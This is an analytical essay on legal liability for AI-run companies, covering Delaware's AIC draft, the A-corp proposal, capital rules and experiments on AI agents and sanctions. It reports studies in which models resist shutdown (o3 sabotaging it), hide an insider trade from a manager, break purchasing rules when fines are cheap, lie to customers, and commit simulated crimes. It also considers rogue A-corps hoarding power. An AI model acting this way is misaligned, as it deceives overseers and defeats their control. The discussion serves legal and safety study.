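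If the developer and the owner are different firms, an AIC that has paid victims may want to recover the money from the developer. But only the owner can sue in the AIC's name, and an owner that expects to close the AIC anyway and relies on the same developer for its other products may not bother. Under Wagner's proposal for assembled robots, an insurer would pursue the firm at fault. Under the draft, victims would have to sue the developer themselves or hope that a court appoints a receiver who does.

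### The supervised trial

The trial, or regulatory sandbox, would last 30 months, and each test at most 24. A committee under the Secretary of State would approve applicants. Its other voting members would include the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court, two lawyers and two people with experience in AI. Applicants would have to describe the risks to the public and swear that they can shut the agent down. The committee could exempt them from particular regulations if the agency responsible agreed, but not from criminal or consumer protection law.

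The committee can also attach conditions to its approval, so it could require the $100,000 precaution. That would work however little the AIC owned, if the committee knew which precaution to ask for. Officials could suspend a test immediately, and have the AIC dissolved, if they had reasonable grounds to think it was harming the state's residents. During the trial, this direct supervision may do more to prevent accidents than the liability rules. The exact capital rules would matter more if Delaware later made AICs permanent and dropped the committee.

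An AIC in the trial may test its product only with other entities, not with individual consumers, and it must tell those entities about the liability shield beforehand. These trading partners, like Hansmann and Kraakman's bank, can protect themselves in advance, but bystanders cannot. When the committee weighs an application, it must look for a plan to protect trading partners if a test fails, but that provision does not mention anyone else.

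Victims who sue late might find that the evidence is gone. Owners must keep their records for two years after leaving the trial, but some victims would have three years from the notice of an AIC's dissolution to sue. The act would expire 36 months after its enactment and has no clause of its own on claims still pending then. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, points out that many of the records companies submit to officials would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law. A victim could still demand documents from the AIC in court.

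### Supporters and critics

*Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (Delaware Department of State, 2025) presented a joint resolution of the legislature as a first step toward the trial, which still needed legislation. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the fullest case for the resulting proposal in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. John Nay is the chief executive of Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the plan for industry, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

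They argue that several states' laws already do not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company, and that a ban would not work. They think it is better to give the agent a legal form, so that there is a "defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". If the United States offers no such form, they expect the business to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

Their argument is strongest if the alternative is an ordinary limited liability company run by an AI system. Delaware does not require such a company to hold any minimum capital, keep a log of its manager's actions or obtain a committee's approval. The argument is weaker if the alternative is a deployer that runs the agent in its own name, because victims can already sue the deployer, which usually has more money than a company run by an AI agent would.

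Firms could keep using ordinary companies, so they need a reason to choose an AIC. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's principal author, told the news site Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to join would be the liability shield. The shield is most valuable to businesses that could do far more harm than they can pay for. When asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough", but added that he did not think a company would do that in the real world. The committee could refuse such an application, but the draft itself excludes only banking.

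Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an owner loses its protection if it leaves the AIC short of capital or uses it to commit fraud or willfully break the law. An owner that refuses to add $9 million to the $1 million AIC after an accident has arguably left it short of capital, so this rule does not settle whether that owner stays protected.

Patibanda-Sanchez's office would also set the minimum capital amount, and she has said that fees from a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to the state's revenues. According to Spotlight Delaware, the state already collects more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees on companies, about a third of its revenue. A high minimum would protect victims but attract fewer companies, and many of the victims would live in other states. If the bill required the Secretary to base the minimum on possible harm, it would reduce this conflict of interest.

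Two corporate law commentators have opposite worries about the AIC's liability shield. Jenkins (2026), in *Delaware Contemplates an “Artificial Intelligence Company”*, reports that Ann Lipton, on the Business Law Prof Blog, questions whether an AIC would give owners the protection they expect. The duty to add capital and the owner's liability for its own conduct are both reasons for doubt. Jenkins himself asks why anyone would want an entity "designed to protect the owners of Skynet from liability", referring to the murderous AI system in the *Terminator* films. If the shield is as weak as Lipton suspects, Jenkins has less to fear, but firms also have less reason to form an AIC.

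On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer to request documents about the plan. The headline of the committee's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, cites the "potential for harm" and a "lack of transparency". According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Comer wants details of safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warns that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do on AI. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter. TechSpot also cites Andrew Baker, a Berkeley law professor, who finds the shield too generous and its justification underdeveloped.

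Quinn reported that nobody had introduced the bill in Delaware's legislature as of November 19, 2026. Legislators are likely to consider it in 2027. Because the bill would impose a tax and fees, it needs votes from three fifths of the members of each house.

### Argentina's proposal

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill for companies operated by AI in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Press accounts of the liability rule differ. In July, Stanciuc's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reported that each company would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. A promoter with $20 million would have good reason to spend $100,000 on care, whatever the company's capital, while a hired promoter with few assets would add almost nothing.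 In September, El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026) reported that Milei, on a visit to New York, had promised AI companies "limited liability". If that promise covers the promoter, victims in Argentina could collect only what the company owned, as could victims in Delaware if courts let owners close an AIC without further liability.

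## The argument that liability should act on the AI system itself

Most liability rules prevent harm by giving people or companies a reason to take care. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that the law will also have to give AI systems such a reason. They want the people who make and use AI agents to stay liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. But nobody can supervise everything an autonomous agent does, so they expect that holding only humans liable would leave much of the harm undeterred.

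Proponents of this argument compare the agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. Walmart can screen applicants and supervise its staff, and courts can make it pay if it does this badly. But the employee knows his own plans and can prevent the crime by not committing it, so it would be perverse to hold only Walmart liable. An AI agent's owner is in Walmart's position, because the agent's behavior depends on its training, its instructions, its memory and what it encounters while working, and checking every decision could cost more than the agent saves.

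Suppose the system in the running example becomes more autonomous, so that human monitoring costs $200,000 but still prevents only $150,000 of expected harm. Even an owner who must pay for all the harm would not pay for the monitoring, and should not. Suppose also that the AI system could prevent the same accidents for $10,000 by taking a slower and safer route to its goal. A fully liable owner would tell it to do so, but the system may not comply if it has other goals and nobody can check. If the system acted to protect an AI entity's funds, it would take the safer route once those funds exceeded about $670,000. That is a tenth of what the $100,000 precaution required, so the argument is most persuasive where the AI system can avoid harm much more cheaply than any human.

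This does not require the system to be conscious or to fear anything. Whatever its goal, it needs computing power to run and usually money to get things done, so losing either makes it less likely to succeed. AI safety researchers generally regard the tendency of goal-directed systems to acquire resources as a danger, but Arbel and colleagues want to use it to influence the systems' behavior through liability.

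### Two problems of identity

A court can't penalize an AI agent that it can't identify. In the article's main example, a user in 2030 lets an AI assistant speed up her home internet. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI tells her that her network has been using a defense contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

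"Thin" identity, as the article calls it, would tie each act of an AI system to a human, so that a court could ask whether that person had been careless. Banks already do something similar when they check who is behind an account. Identifying the person is harder when people hide their connection to an agent, or when the connection is lost. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that keeps publishing and collecting payments after the record of its owner has disappeared. He would let the first party to gain access and take custody become the new owner, and would offer a bounty if nobody wants it. Future victims would then have someone to sue, but a new owner would probably refuse to take on the old debts.

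"Thick" identity would tell AI agents apart by their goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty does not care about Anna, and Anna takes the blame for everything, Betty has no reason to behave. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, punishing Anna still achieves little, because she can give Betty her money beforehand. The law would therefore have to treat the indifferent twins as two agents and the cooperating twins as one.

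This is much harder with AI systems. Copies of one model may work toward a single goal or compete with each other. An agent may combine models from several companies, and its owner may replace its parts one at a time until none of the originals remain. Researchers also cannot reliably determine a system's goals from its internal workings.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it, much as in the Delaware draft. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are and publicly record any change of ownership.

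An A-corp would act through digital certificates. The owner would give a master key to an AI manager, which could then issue narrower permissions to other AI systems. One system might be allowed to view network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check each permission against a public registry, using technology like that which web browsers use to confirm a site's identity. Any act with a valid certificate would count as the company's own, so the company could not argue that a subordinate agent had exceeded its authority.

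Certificates would work well for contracts and payments, because the other party can refuse to deal with an agent that has none. They would work less well for accidents and break-ins. The agent that hacked Australia's Medicare portal did so without permission, and a similar agent would have no reason to present a certificate. Investigators would have to trace it some other way, perhaps through whoever sold it computing power. The article also states that without the certificate an A-corp has legally "done nothing". Taken literally, this would let an A-corp escape liability for a break-in by its own agent, so courts would need a separate rule for acts without a certificate.

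The A-corp proposal accepts that voluntary adoption would not protect strangers, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle. It would eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to act through A-corps, and businesses to check the agents' credentials. A business that failed to check might become jointly liable. A milder version would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

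### What competition would select for

The A-corp is supposed to solve the problem of thick identity without anyone having to discover an AI system's goals. The AI manager needs the company's money, so it has a reason to share control only with systems that have similar goals. Suppose one copy of a model wants to book its user a flight to Istanbul, and another wants to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the master key, it might let the other copy research taxis to the airport but not buy the ticket.

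Arbel and colleagues call A-corps "markets for personal identity" and rely on competition to correct the mistakes that managers will make. If two systems with conflicting goals both control an A-corp, each will try to spend its money before the other does, and the company will fail. The companies that survive will be those whose managers share a consistent set of goals. Such a company should respond to liability because damages would leave it with less money to pursue those goals.

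Competition may well make A-corps coherent, but a coherent A-corp is not necessarily careful. Suppose that two strictly liable A-corps each have $1 million, and that the running example's figures are annual. The careful one expects to spend $105,000 a year on precautions and damages, while the careless one expects to lose $20,000. Competition favors the careless one because it can charge less and will probably go ten years without an accident. If each had $10 million, the careful company would have lower expected costs, but the careless one would probably still look more successful for many years.

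### Limited liability for the owners

Arbel and colleagues would give A-corp owners limited liability. They think this leaves enough human accountability, because owders can lose their investment and existing law would still reach many of those who could have prevented the harm. Courts could pierce the corporate veil if an A-corp had too little capital, and people who gave harmful instructions or carelessly built a harmful system would remain liable. Arbel and colleagues also think that making the owner pay has no deterrent value, and may be unfair, if nobody could practicably have prevented the harm.

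They also expect limited liability to encourage people to use A-corps instead of running anonymous agents. But this reason for limited liability is much weaker once A-corps become compulsory, as they want.

The claim about deterrence leaves out the owner's choice of whether to use the system at all. Even if no precaution is available, a fully liable owner has a reason to leave the system off when its expected harm exceeds its value. An owner who can lose only $1 million has far less reason to do so. Full liability would also give the owner a reason to choose a safer model, even if supervising the model were impossible.

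The A-corp proposal does not require limited liability. Under the proposal, courts could pierce the veil more often, or owners could even be made fully liable, if experience showed that this was necessary. How much limited liability affects owners' care is partly an empirical question, and evidence from ordinary companies is relevant to it. An A-corp with fully liable owners would keep most of the proposal's advantages, since the registry, the certificates and the AI manager's incentives do not depend on limited liability.

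### Rights and punishment

Salib and Goldstein had already argued for giving AI systems economic rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They were concerned with conflict between humans and advanced AI systems that have different goals. They argued that if AI systems had no rights, the two sides would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by disempowering the other even though both would prefer peace. Giving AI systems rights to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims would let the two sides trade, so an AI system would have something to lose by turning to violence.

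Under that proposal, the AI system would hold the rights for its own benefit, whereas an A-corp has human owners who are entitled to its profits. The A-corp therefore ensures that courts can still reach a human, but it gives the AI system a much weaker claim to the money meant to motivate it.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch considered whether to punish AI systems for harm that would be a crime if a person caused it, but for which no human is criminally responsible. They thought the law could coherently punish an AI system, much as it punishes companies, and that this might deter developers, owners and users, who would lose a valuable system. But they concluded that the drawbacks and radical legal changes were not justified, and preferred modest changes to the criminal law for humans, possibly with wider civil liability. The deterrence they describe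 mostly works through people, so it does not require the AI system to respond to punishment.

### Whether AI agents respond to sanctions

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that fines would deter AI agents, because these agents do not value money or freedom by default. Arbel and colleagues answer that any agent capable of pursuing a goal adjusts to costs and obstacles. They built an online simulation in which language models face changing legal incentives, and they invite skeptics to try it. They do not report which models the simulation uses or how much the models' behavior changes, so the simulation adds little to their argument.

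*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) provides more direct evidence from tests of twelve language models as purchasing assistants for a company. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, while the cheapest with a required environmental certificate charged $5,200. The researchers varied how firmly the prompt stated the rule and what it said about enforcement, and ran each combination 25 times. The penalties ranged from a $2,400 fine with an unlikely audit, which made breaking the rule cheaper on average, to a $7,200 fine with a likely audit, which made compliance cheaper.

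When the prompt stated the rule as a command without mentioning a fine, ten of the twelve models always complied. Adding the small fine lowered compliance in seven models. The table shows the percentage of compliant choices for five models.

| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Command, small fine | Compliance optional, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 68 |
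| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 18 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 27 |

With only 25 runs per combination, each figure is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way, but the largest changes are much too large to be chance. Gemini seems to have treated the small fine as a price worth paying, and it returned to full compliance when the command came with the large fine. But when the prompt described compliance as optional, Gemini usually chose the uncertified supplier despite the large fine, even though this cost more on average. The models therefore respond to penalties, but not as consistently as the economic model assumes.

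The results also suggest that telling an AI agent how little it can lose is risky. An A-corp with $1 million that may cause $10 million of harm is in much the same position as the company facing a small fine. A model that would have obeyed a plain safety rule might break it after calculating that expected damages are lower than the cost of compliance. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving penalty figures out of the prompts of models like Gemini and Gemma. But an A-corp's manager would need to know the company's potential liabilities to run it.

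The fines in this experiment would have fallen on the agent's employer. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) penalized the agents themselves. They placed ten agents, all running the same Grok model, in a simulated town where they could work and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal or commit arson. Over five runs without enforcement, the agents committed 191 crimes. With sanctions for proven crimes, they committed 267 over five runs where proof was uncertain and 260 over five where the software recorded every act. But the agents reported few of these crimes, because they had to go to the police station to report them.

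The researchers then let agents file reports from anywhere. The agents committed 154 crimes with uncertain proof and 118 with certain proof, and received 57 sanctions altogether. After 49 of these sanctions, the same agent committed another crime, typically within one simulated hour. One agent, whose instructions told it to "manufacture productive conflict", received 54 of the sanctions. It treated reports against it as more conflict.

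This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it looks. A typical crime earned the offender 80 points of influence, which raised its pay, and a proven report took away 210. Offenders therefore gained influence on average unless victims or witnesses reported and proved more than 38 percent of crimes. They reported only about a third, so an agent that calculated perfectly would have kept offending. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 when it was certain, which may indicate deterrence. However, their prompts also stated how likely proof was, and each version had only five runs.

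In another five runs, the software blocked every criminal action, and there were no crimes. This works regardless of what the agent owns or whether it responds to penalties, but only for actions the designers anticipated.

Other experiments give mixed results. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested a market game in which two or three AI agents set prices and a language model acting as a "warden" imposed fines. The fines generally had a minor effect on collusion and did not always reduce it, but they came to only a few percent of profits, so larger ones might have worked better. The paper notes that Syrnikov and colleagues found greater improvements in a game where firms choose quantities instead of prices. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues, *Law in Silico* (2025), in which agents that perceived harsher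 punishments committed fewer simulated crimes in single decisions.

A sanction can also reduce harm without changing what the agent tries to do. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), an AI merchant was told to lie about its products only as much as the reputation system would tolerate, but it misjudged the limit and lied far more. Its score on a measure of consumer harm was 0.24 to 0.35 under a rule that lowered its reputation with every excess complaint, compared with 0.52 to 0.71 under a rule that reacted only when complaints crossed a threshold. The first rule reduced the merchant's sales, so its lies reached fewer customers. Damages that bankrupt a careless A-corp could have a similar effect, though only after someone had been harmed.

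Informal sanctions on AI agents are largely untested. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, nobody knows whether disapproval from other AI agents changes an agent's later conduct.

The evidence is thin. None of these experiments gave an AI agent substantial assets of its own and then threatened them with a lawsuit, as the A-corp would. The simulated town came closest, because agents that ran out of credits could die, but it used one model and runs of two or three simulated days. The results suggest that penalties sometimes change what language models do, but they don't show that liability would reliably make an AI manager careful.

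### Agents with nothing to lose

An AI agent that exists for a single task may be gone before anyone sues. A copied agent may lose little when a court closes one company, if other copies keep pursuing the same goal. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the prompt described the model as the only copy, which would never run again, models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. This suggests that some models act as if they have less to lose when other copies exist.

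They answer that the A-corp outlives its agents. A manager that creates a short-lived agent will still need the company's money after the agent is gone, so it has a reason to restrict and monitor that agent. Copies inside the same A-corp share its funds, and a copy that escapes will find it hard to buy computing power without a certificate. This is a good answer for subordinate agents if the manager expects to stay in charge. It is less convincing for escaped copies, because sellers of computing power in every country would have to check certificates.

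The AI manager also may not lose anything when the company pays damages, because the money belongs to the human owner. If the manager has exactly the owner's goals, it will protect the money, but then making the owner liable would have much the same effect. Liability on the AI system adds most when its goals differ from the owner's, but then the owner has no reason to let the system spend company money on its own goals, and can take the money out as dividends. The authors acknowledge this and suggest that the owner of a profitable A-corp might pay its AI manager a kind of salary by letting it use some of the assets as it liked.

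Such a salary would probably be small compared with the harm at stake. Suppose the AI manager controls $50,000 for its own purposes and loses all of it if an accident occurs. The precaution reduces the chance of an accident by 1.5 percentage points, so it saves the manager $750 on average. That would be enough for the manager to spend the owner's money on the precaution, but it would be a weak reason to take the precaution if doing so made the manager's own goal harder to reach.

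### Hiding harm instead of preventing it

Liability gives an AI agent a reason to prevent harm, but also a reason to hide it. Suppose an A-corp with $10 million could conceal most of its accidents, so that victims recovered damages only one time in five. Concealment would reduce its expected damages from $200,000 to $40,000. Taking care costs it $150,000 in total, so it would do better to hide accidents whenever hiding them costs less than $110,000. A court could multiply the damages by five to make up for the accidents it never hears about, but the A-corp would then need $50 million to pay them and has only $10 million.

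Okamoto and colleagues found little concealment. In 96 percent of more than 6,700 violations, the model mentioned the environmental rule while recommending a supplier that broke it. But these models would have gained nothing by omitting it. The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2024), in which GPT-4, acting as a trader under pressure to perform, made an illegal insider trade and then hid its reasoning from its manager.

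Arbel and colleagues point to the A-corp's signed records, which would let investigators trace a transaction back to the permission that authorized it. In the simulated town, when agents could report from anywhere, conclusive records raised the share of reports that led to a sanction from 42 to 92 percent. Some crimes still went unreported, and offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported those offenders. An A-corp's victims would similarly need to realize that an AI system had harmed them before the records could help.

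### What developers would do

Developers might also do less to reduce risk if courts came to believe that AI agents' own incentives were enough. In a negligence case, a developer could argue that further testing was unnecessary because the A-corp's manager already had strong incentives to behave well. Under the proposal, developers would remain liable for carelessly creating a harmful system, but it leaves open how much care a court would expect.

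A-corps with enough money could strengthen developers' incentives, because they would pay more for a safer model, and an AI manager might be better than a human deployer at judging which model is safer. Poorly funded A-corps would pay developers as little for safety as deployers shielded from liability would.

Arbel and colleagues also suggest training AI systems as parts of A-corps, so that training rewards them for responding to legal incentives. This might produce the careful managers that the proposal needs, but it might also teach the systems to avoid court judgments by whatever means work, including concealment, unless the developer could detect and penalize such behavior during training.

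### Whether A-corps would accumulate power

An AI system that intends to turn against humans could behave well until it had enough money and computing power to succeed, and an A-corp would let it collect both legally. Arbel and colleagues reply that such a system would seek resources anyway, in ways that are harder to see, whereas a company's assets are visible and a court can confiscate them. Giving the system a lawful way to pursue its goals also makes rebellion less attractive, and other A-corps that profit from trade would have reasons to help stop a rogue one.

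Confiscation works only while the state is stronger than the company and knows that something is wrong. Other A-corps might also fail to intervene because they share the rogue company's goals, which is possible if many of them run on the same model.

A slower danger is that A-corps might come to own much of the economy without breaking any law. The paper answers that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could exclude them from critical sectors, let them grow only after they had proved trustworthy, or require developers to train models differently so that the models did not all share the same goals.

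These replies hold only if legislatures remain willing to restrain A-corps that have become rich. Like other companies, a wealthy A-corp could pay for lobbying, which it could use to gain further rights, as Hoel and Aguirre fear. Keeping A-corps poor to avoid this problem would undermine the proposal, because liability deters them only if they have a lot to lose.

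## Whether capital rules survive many small entities and one shared model

A capital requirement that makes one AI entity careful may fail once owners can create dozens of them. Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, makes this objection in *Personhood for AI Entities*. In the abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and separate property, and asks when such a grant is compatible with efficient care. Zucca notes that AI entities cost almost nothing to create and that many run on the same model, and adds that capital rules like those for insurers can leave almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures. The abstract includes no calculations, but the running example can reproduce most of its conclusions.

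### Splitting one business into ten

Suppose an owner runs ten AI agents. Each has a 2 percent chance per year of causing $10 million of harm, or 0.5 percent if the owner spends $100,000 on care for that agent. All ten belong to one strictly liable entity with $10 million, and their accidents are independent. Taking care with one agent reduces expected harm by $150,000. It saves the entity between $125,000 and $143,000, depending on how careful the entity is with the other nine, because a second accident costs a bankrupt entity nothing. The saving still exceeds the $100,000 cost of care, so the entity takes care with all ten.

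If the owner moves each agent into its own entity with $1 million, the total capital stays the same, but an accident costs the owner only the $1 million in the entity that caused it. Taking care would now save the owner only $15,000 per agent in expected liability, which is less than the care costs, so the owner takes none. The owner's expected cost falls from about $1.49 million to $200,000, while society's rises from $1.5 million to $2 million.

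The owner does not have to split the business this finely, as the table shows.

| Entities | Agents in each | Capital of each | Most that care for one agent saves | Takes care? | Owner's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $10 million | $143,000 | Yes | $1.49 million |
| 2 | 5 | $5 million | $74,000 | No | $961,000 |
| 5 | 2 | $2 million | $30,000 | No | $396,000 |
| 10 | 1 | $1 million | $15,000 | No | $200,000 |

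Zucca finds that owners keep most of the liability shield even when each entity holds a few agents. With two agents per entity, an owner saves about 85 percent of what they would save by putting every agent in its own entity, so a rule against single-agent entities would achieve little.

Zucca also concludes that per-entity capital requirements lose their force. This is true of a rule that requires $1 million per agent, since an owner of ten agents can meet it with one entity or with ten. A flat minimum of $1 million per entity fails even without splitting, because the owner can put all ten agents into one entity with $1 million. But a flat minimum of $10 million survives, because ten entities would need $100 million and the owner would do better to keep the agents together. Like any high minimum, however, it keeps out small operators.

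Owners of dangerous businesses have split them up before. Hansmann and Kraakman describe tobacco and hazardous waste companies that put risky activities into separate subsidiaries. Philip Morris said openly that it had formed its holding company partly to "better insulate each business" from the liabilities of the others. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian sued the owner of ten New York taxi companies with two cabs each, and the court held that the companies' lack of money was not enough by itself to make him personally liable. Hansmann and Kraakman say that cabs in such cases carry the minimum insurance that state law requires, typically a small fraction of the loss from a serious accident.

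Limited liability normally gives a taxi company a reason to stay small. Each new cab is an asset that victims of accidents involving the company's other cabs can claim, so growth exposes more of the owner's money. Hansmann and Kraakman note that this restraint disappears if an owner can form subsidiaries for free. Forming a company has always been cheap, but each taxi company still needed cabs and drivers. An AI entity may need only a registration and a rented copy of a model, so an owner could expand the business indefinitely without ever having more than $1 million at stake in any one accident.

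### One defect in every entity

Separate entities that run on the same model share its flaws, so their accidents are not independent. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of containing a defect that would cause $10 million of harm through each of ten entities, or $100 million in all. The developer could spend $1 million on a fix that reduces that chance to 0.5 percent. The fix is worth making because it would reduce expected harm by $1.5 million.

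If each entity has $1 million, however, the ten can lose only $10 million in total. The fix saves them $150,000, so they would pay the developer at most that much for it. Merging them into one entity restored the incentive to take care in the splitting example, but it doesn't help here, because the merged entity would still have only $10 million to lose.

The developer makes the fix only if it bears at least $66.7 million of the loss, since 1.5 percent of $66.7 million is $1 million. Prices can provide part of this incentive. If deployers can tell that the developer has made the fix and pay $150,000 more for the model as a result, this has the same effect as $10 million of liability, so the developer needs to face only $56.7 million in damages. If they can't tell, it must face the full $66.7 million.

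Using several different models may not protect deployers either. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

Shared errors could also weaken a deployer's monitoring. Bauer describes research by Goel and colleagues in which language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. A deployer may therefore pay for an AI monitor that misses the deployed model's mistakes because it shares them.

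This evidence concerns answers to test questions, and two models that give the same wrong answer won't necessarily cause accidents at the same time. Bauer also cites a study of fifty models by Gorecki and Hardt, which found real similarity between models but not uniformity. A defect that affects every entity at once is therefore the extreme case, and is most plausible when all the entities run the same version of one model.

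### How much of the loss the developer must bear

In the example, it was enough for the developer to bear two thirds of the $100 million loss. Zucca's condition is stricter. The deployers cannot pay $90 million of the loss, and the developer would have to bear almost all of that amount for care to be efficient.

The difference arises because the developer could only make the whole fix or none of it. The fix prevented $1.50 of harm for every dollar it cost, so the developer would make it even if liable for only two thirds of the harm. Real developers can usually test a little more or less, as in Guerra and colleagues' model. A developer that bears less than the whole loss then stops testing too soon.

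Suppose that every $500,000 of safety work halves the chance of the defect, so that $1 million still reduces it from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. If the developer spends *x* and bears a loss of *L*, its total expected cost is

*x* + 0.02 × 2^(−*x*/500,000) × *L*.

The table shows how much it would spend to minimize this sum, and the resulting total cost to society of safety work and harm.

| Loss that reaches the developer | Spending on safety | Chance of the defect | Cost to society |
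|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $0 | 2% | $2 million |
| $50 million | $236,000 | 1.44% | $1.68 million |
| $66.7 million | $443,000 | 1.08% | $1.53 million |
| $90 million | $660,000 | 0.80% | $1.461 million |
| $100 million | $736,000 | 0.72% | $1.457 million |

The developer will do the ideal amount of safety work only if its incentives reflect the full $100 million. If deployers can observe that work, they will pay for the part that protects their own $10 million, so the developer needs to be liable only for the remaining $90 million. If nobody can observe it, the work does not affect the model's price, and the developer must be liable for the full $100 million. Zucca likewise finds that a developer whose safety work is unobservable must bear the full harm its defects cause.

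A legislature does not have to set the developer's share of the loss exactly right. Making a developer bear two thirds of the loss instead of all of it costs society only about $68,000 more. The serious failure is setting the share too low, because a developer that bears less than about $36 million spends nothing. Zucca thinks developers' share is near that low level now, since current liability rules make them bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause.

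Full liability for the developer can also make the defendants pay more than the harm they caused. If the developer pays $100 million for $100 million of harm and the entities still lose their $10 million, the total is $110 million. If the developer's payment replaces the entities' instead, deployers lose their own reason to take care. One solution is to send the extra $10 million to the state, as Shavell proposes for collisions between driverless cars.

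### The comparison with securitization

Zucca compares this arrangement to a securitization. A bank makes loans, such as mortgages, and sells them to a separate legal entity, which pays for them by issuing securities to investors. When borrowers default, holders of the senior securities lose money only after holders of the junior ones have lost their whole investment. The bank, called the originator, knows most about the quality of the loans. If it has sold all the risk, it has little reason to check whether borrowers can repay.

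In Zucca's comparison, the developer is the originator. The AI entities' capital absorbs the first $10 million of losses, as junior securities would, and victims, like senior investors, bear the rest. But an investor who distrusts the loans can demand a higher return or refuse to buy, whereas a stranger injured by an AI entity never agreed to the risk and received nothing for it.

After the 2008 financial crisis, American and European regulators generally required someone on the selling side of a securitization to keep at least 5 percent of the risk. A similar rule would give AI developers almost no incentive to reduce risk. A developer that bears 5 percent of a $100 million loss would gain only $75,000 from the $1 million fix, and in the table it spends nothing on safety. As Zucca acknowledges, the 5 percent rule serves a different purpose. Investors in a securitization can also protect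 themselves through the price they pay, so the retained share does not have to provide all of the incentive.

### Capital for a one-in-200-year failure

Legislators might borrow a capital rule from insurance regulation. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Zucca's objection about rare, shared failures is aimed at this kind of standard.

If the accidents of 100 careful deployments are independent, the common pool of $30 million from the earlier example covers them in 99.8 percent of years, so it meets the standard. Suppose instead that all the risk comes from one shared defect, which has a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. Expected harm is still $5 million a year, but there is no loss in 99.5 percent of years, so an empty fund meets the standard.

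The standard therefore requires less capital for the more dangerous arrangement. It encourages a developer to reduce the chance of such a defect to 0.5 percent, because the developer's capital requirement then falls from $1 billion to nothing, but it offers no reward for reducing the chance further. Suppose a fully liable developer has $30 million and could spend $1 million a year to reduce the chance from 0.5 to 0.2 percent. That would prevent $3 million of expected harm but save the developer only $90,000.

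Regulators could instead require enough capital to pay the average loss in the worst 0.5 percent of years, which would be the full $1 billion. The developer would then have reason to do the extra safety work. But if reserves again cost two percentage points a year in lost returns, holding $1 billion would cost $20 million a year, four times the expected harm. Zucca recommends judging capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether they keep firms solvent. By that test, requiring enough capital for the worst case can also be a mistake.

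### Pooling liability across entities under common control

To prevent splitting from weakening the incentive to take care, Zucca proposes aggregating liability across entities under common control, so that each is liable for accidents the others cause. In the splitting example, every accident would again put the full $10 million at risk. Taking care would then save as much as it did with a single entity, and the owner would gain nothing from having ten.

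Owners could still use separate entities for other purposes. Arbel and colleagues expect people to want A-corps partly because nobody will trust an AI agent with unlimited access to a bank account. Under pooling, each agent could still spend only its own entity's money. Lenders and suppliers would be somewhat worse off because they would also have to consider the risks of nine sister entities. Arbel and colleagues would model A-corps' liability on that of ordinary corporations and limited liability companies, which generally do not owe their sister companies' debts.

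The harder problem is deciding which entities count as commonly controlled. Hansmann and Kraakman show how easily owners could avoid a partial rule of this kind. If parent companies were liable only for wholly owned subsidiaries, they would sell 5 percent of the shares to someone else. If the rule covered every holding above 50 percent, a parent could keep 49 percent and still control the company, as long as many small investors held the rest. Hansmann and Kraakman also predicted that a proposal to remove limited liability for companies with 25 or fewer shareholders would produce many risky companies with 26 shareholders.

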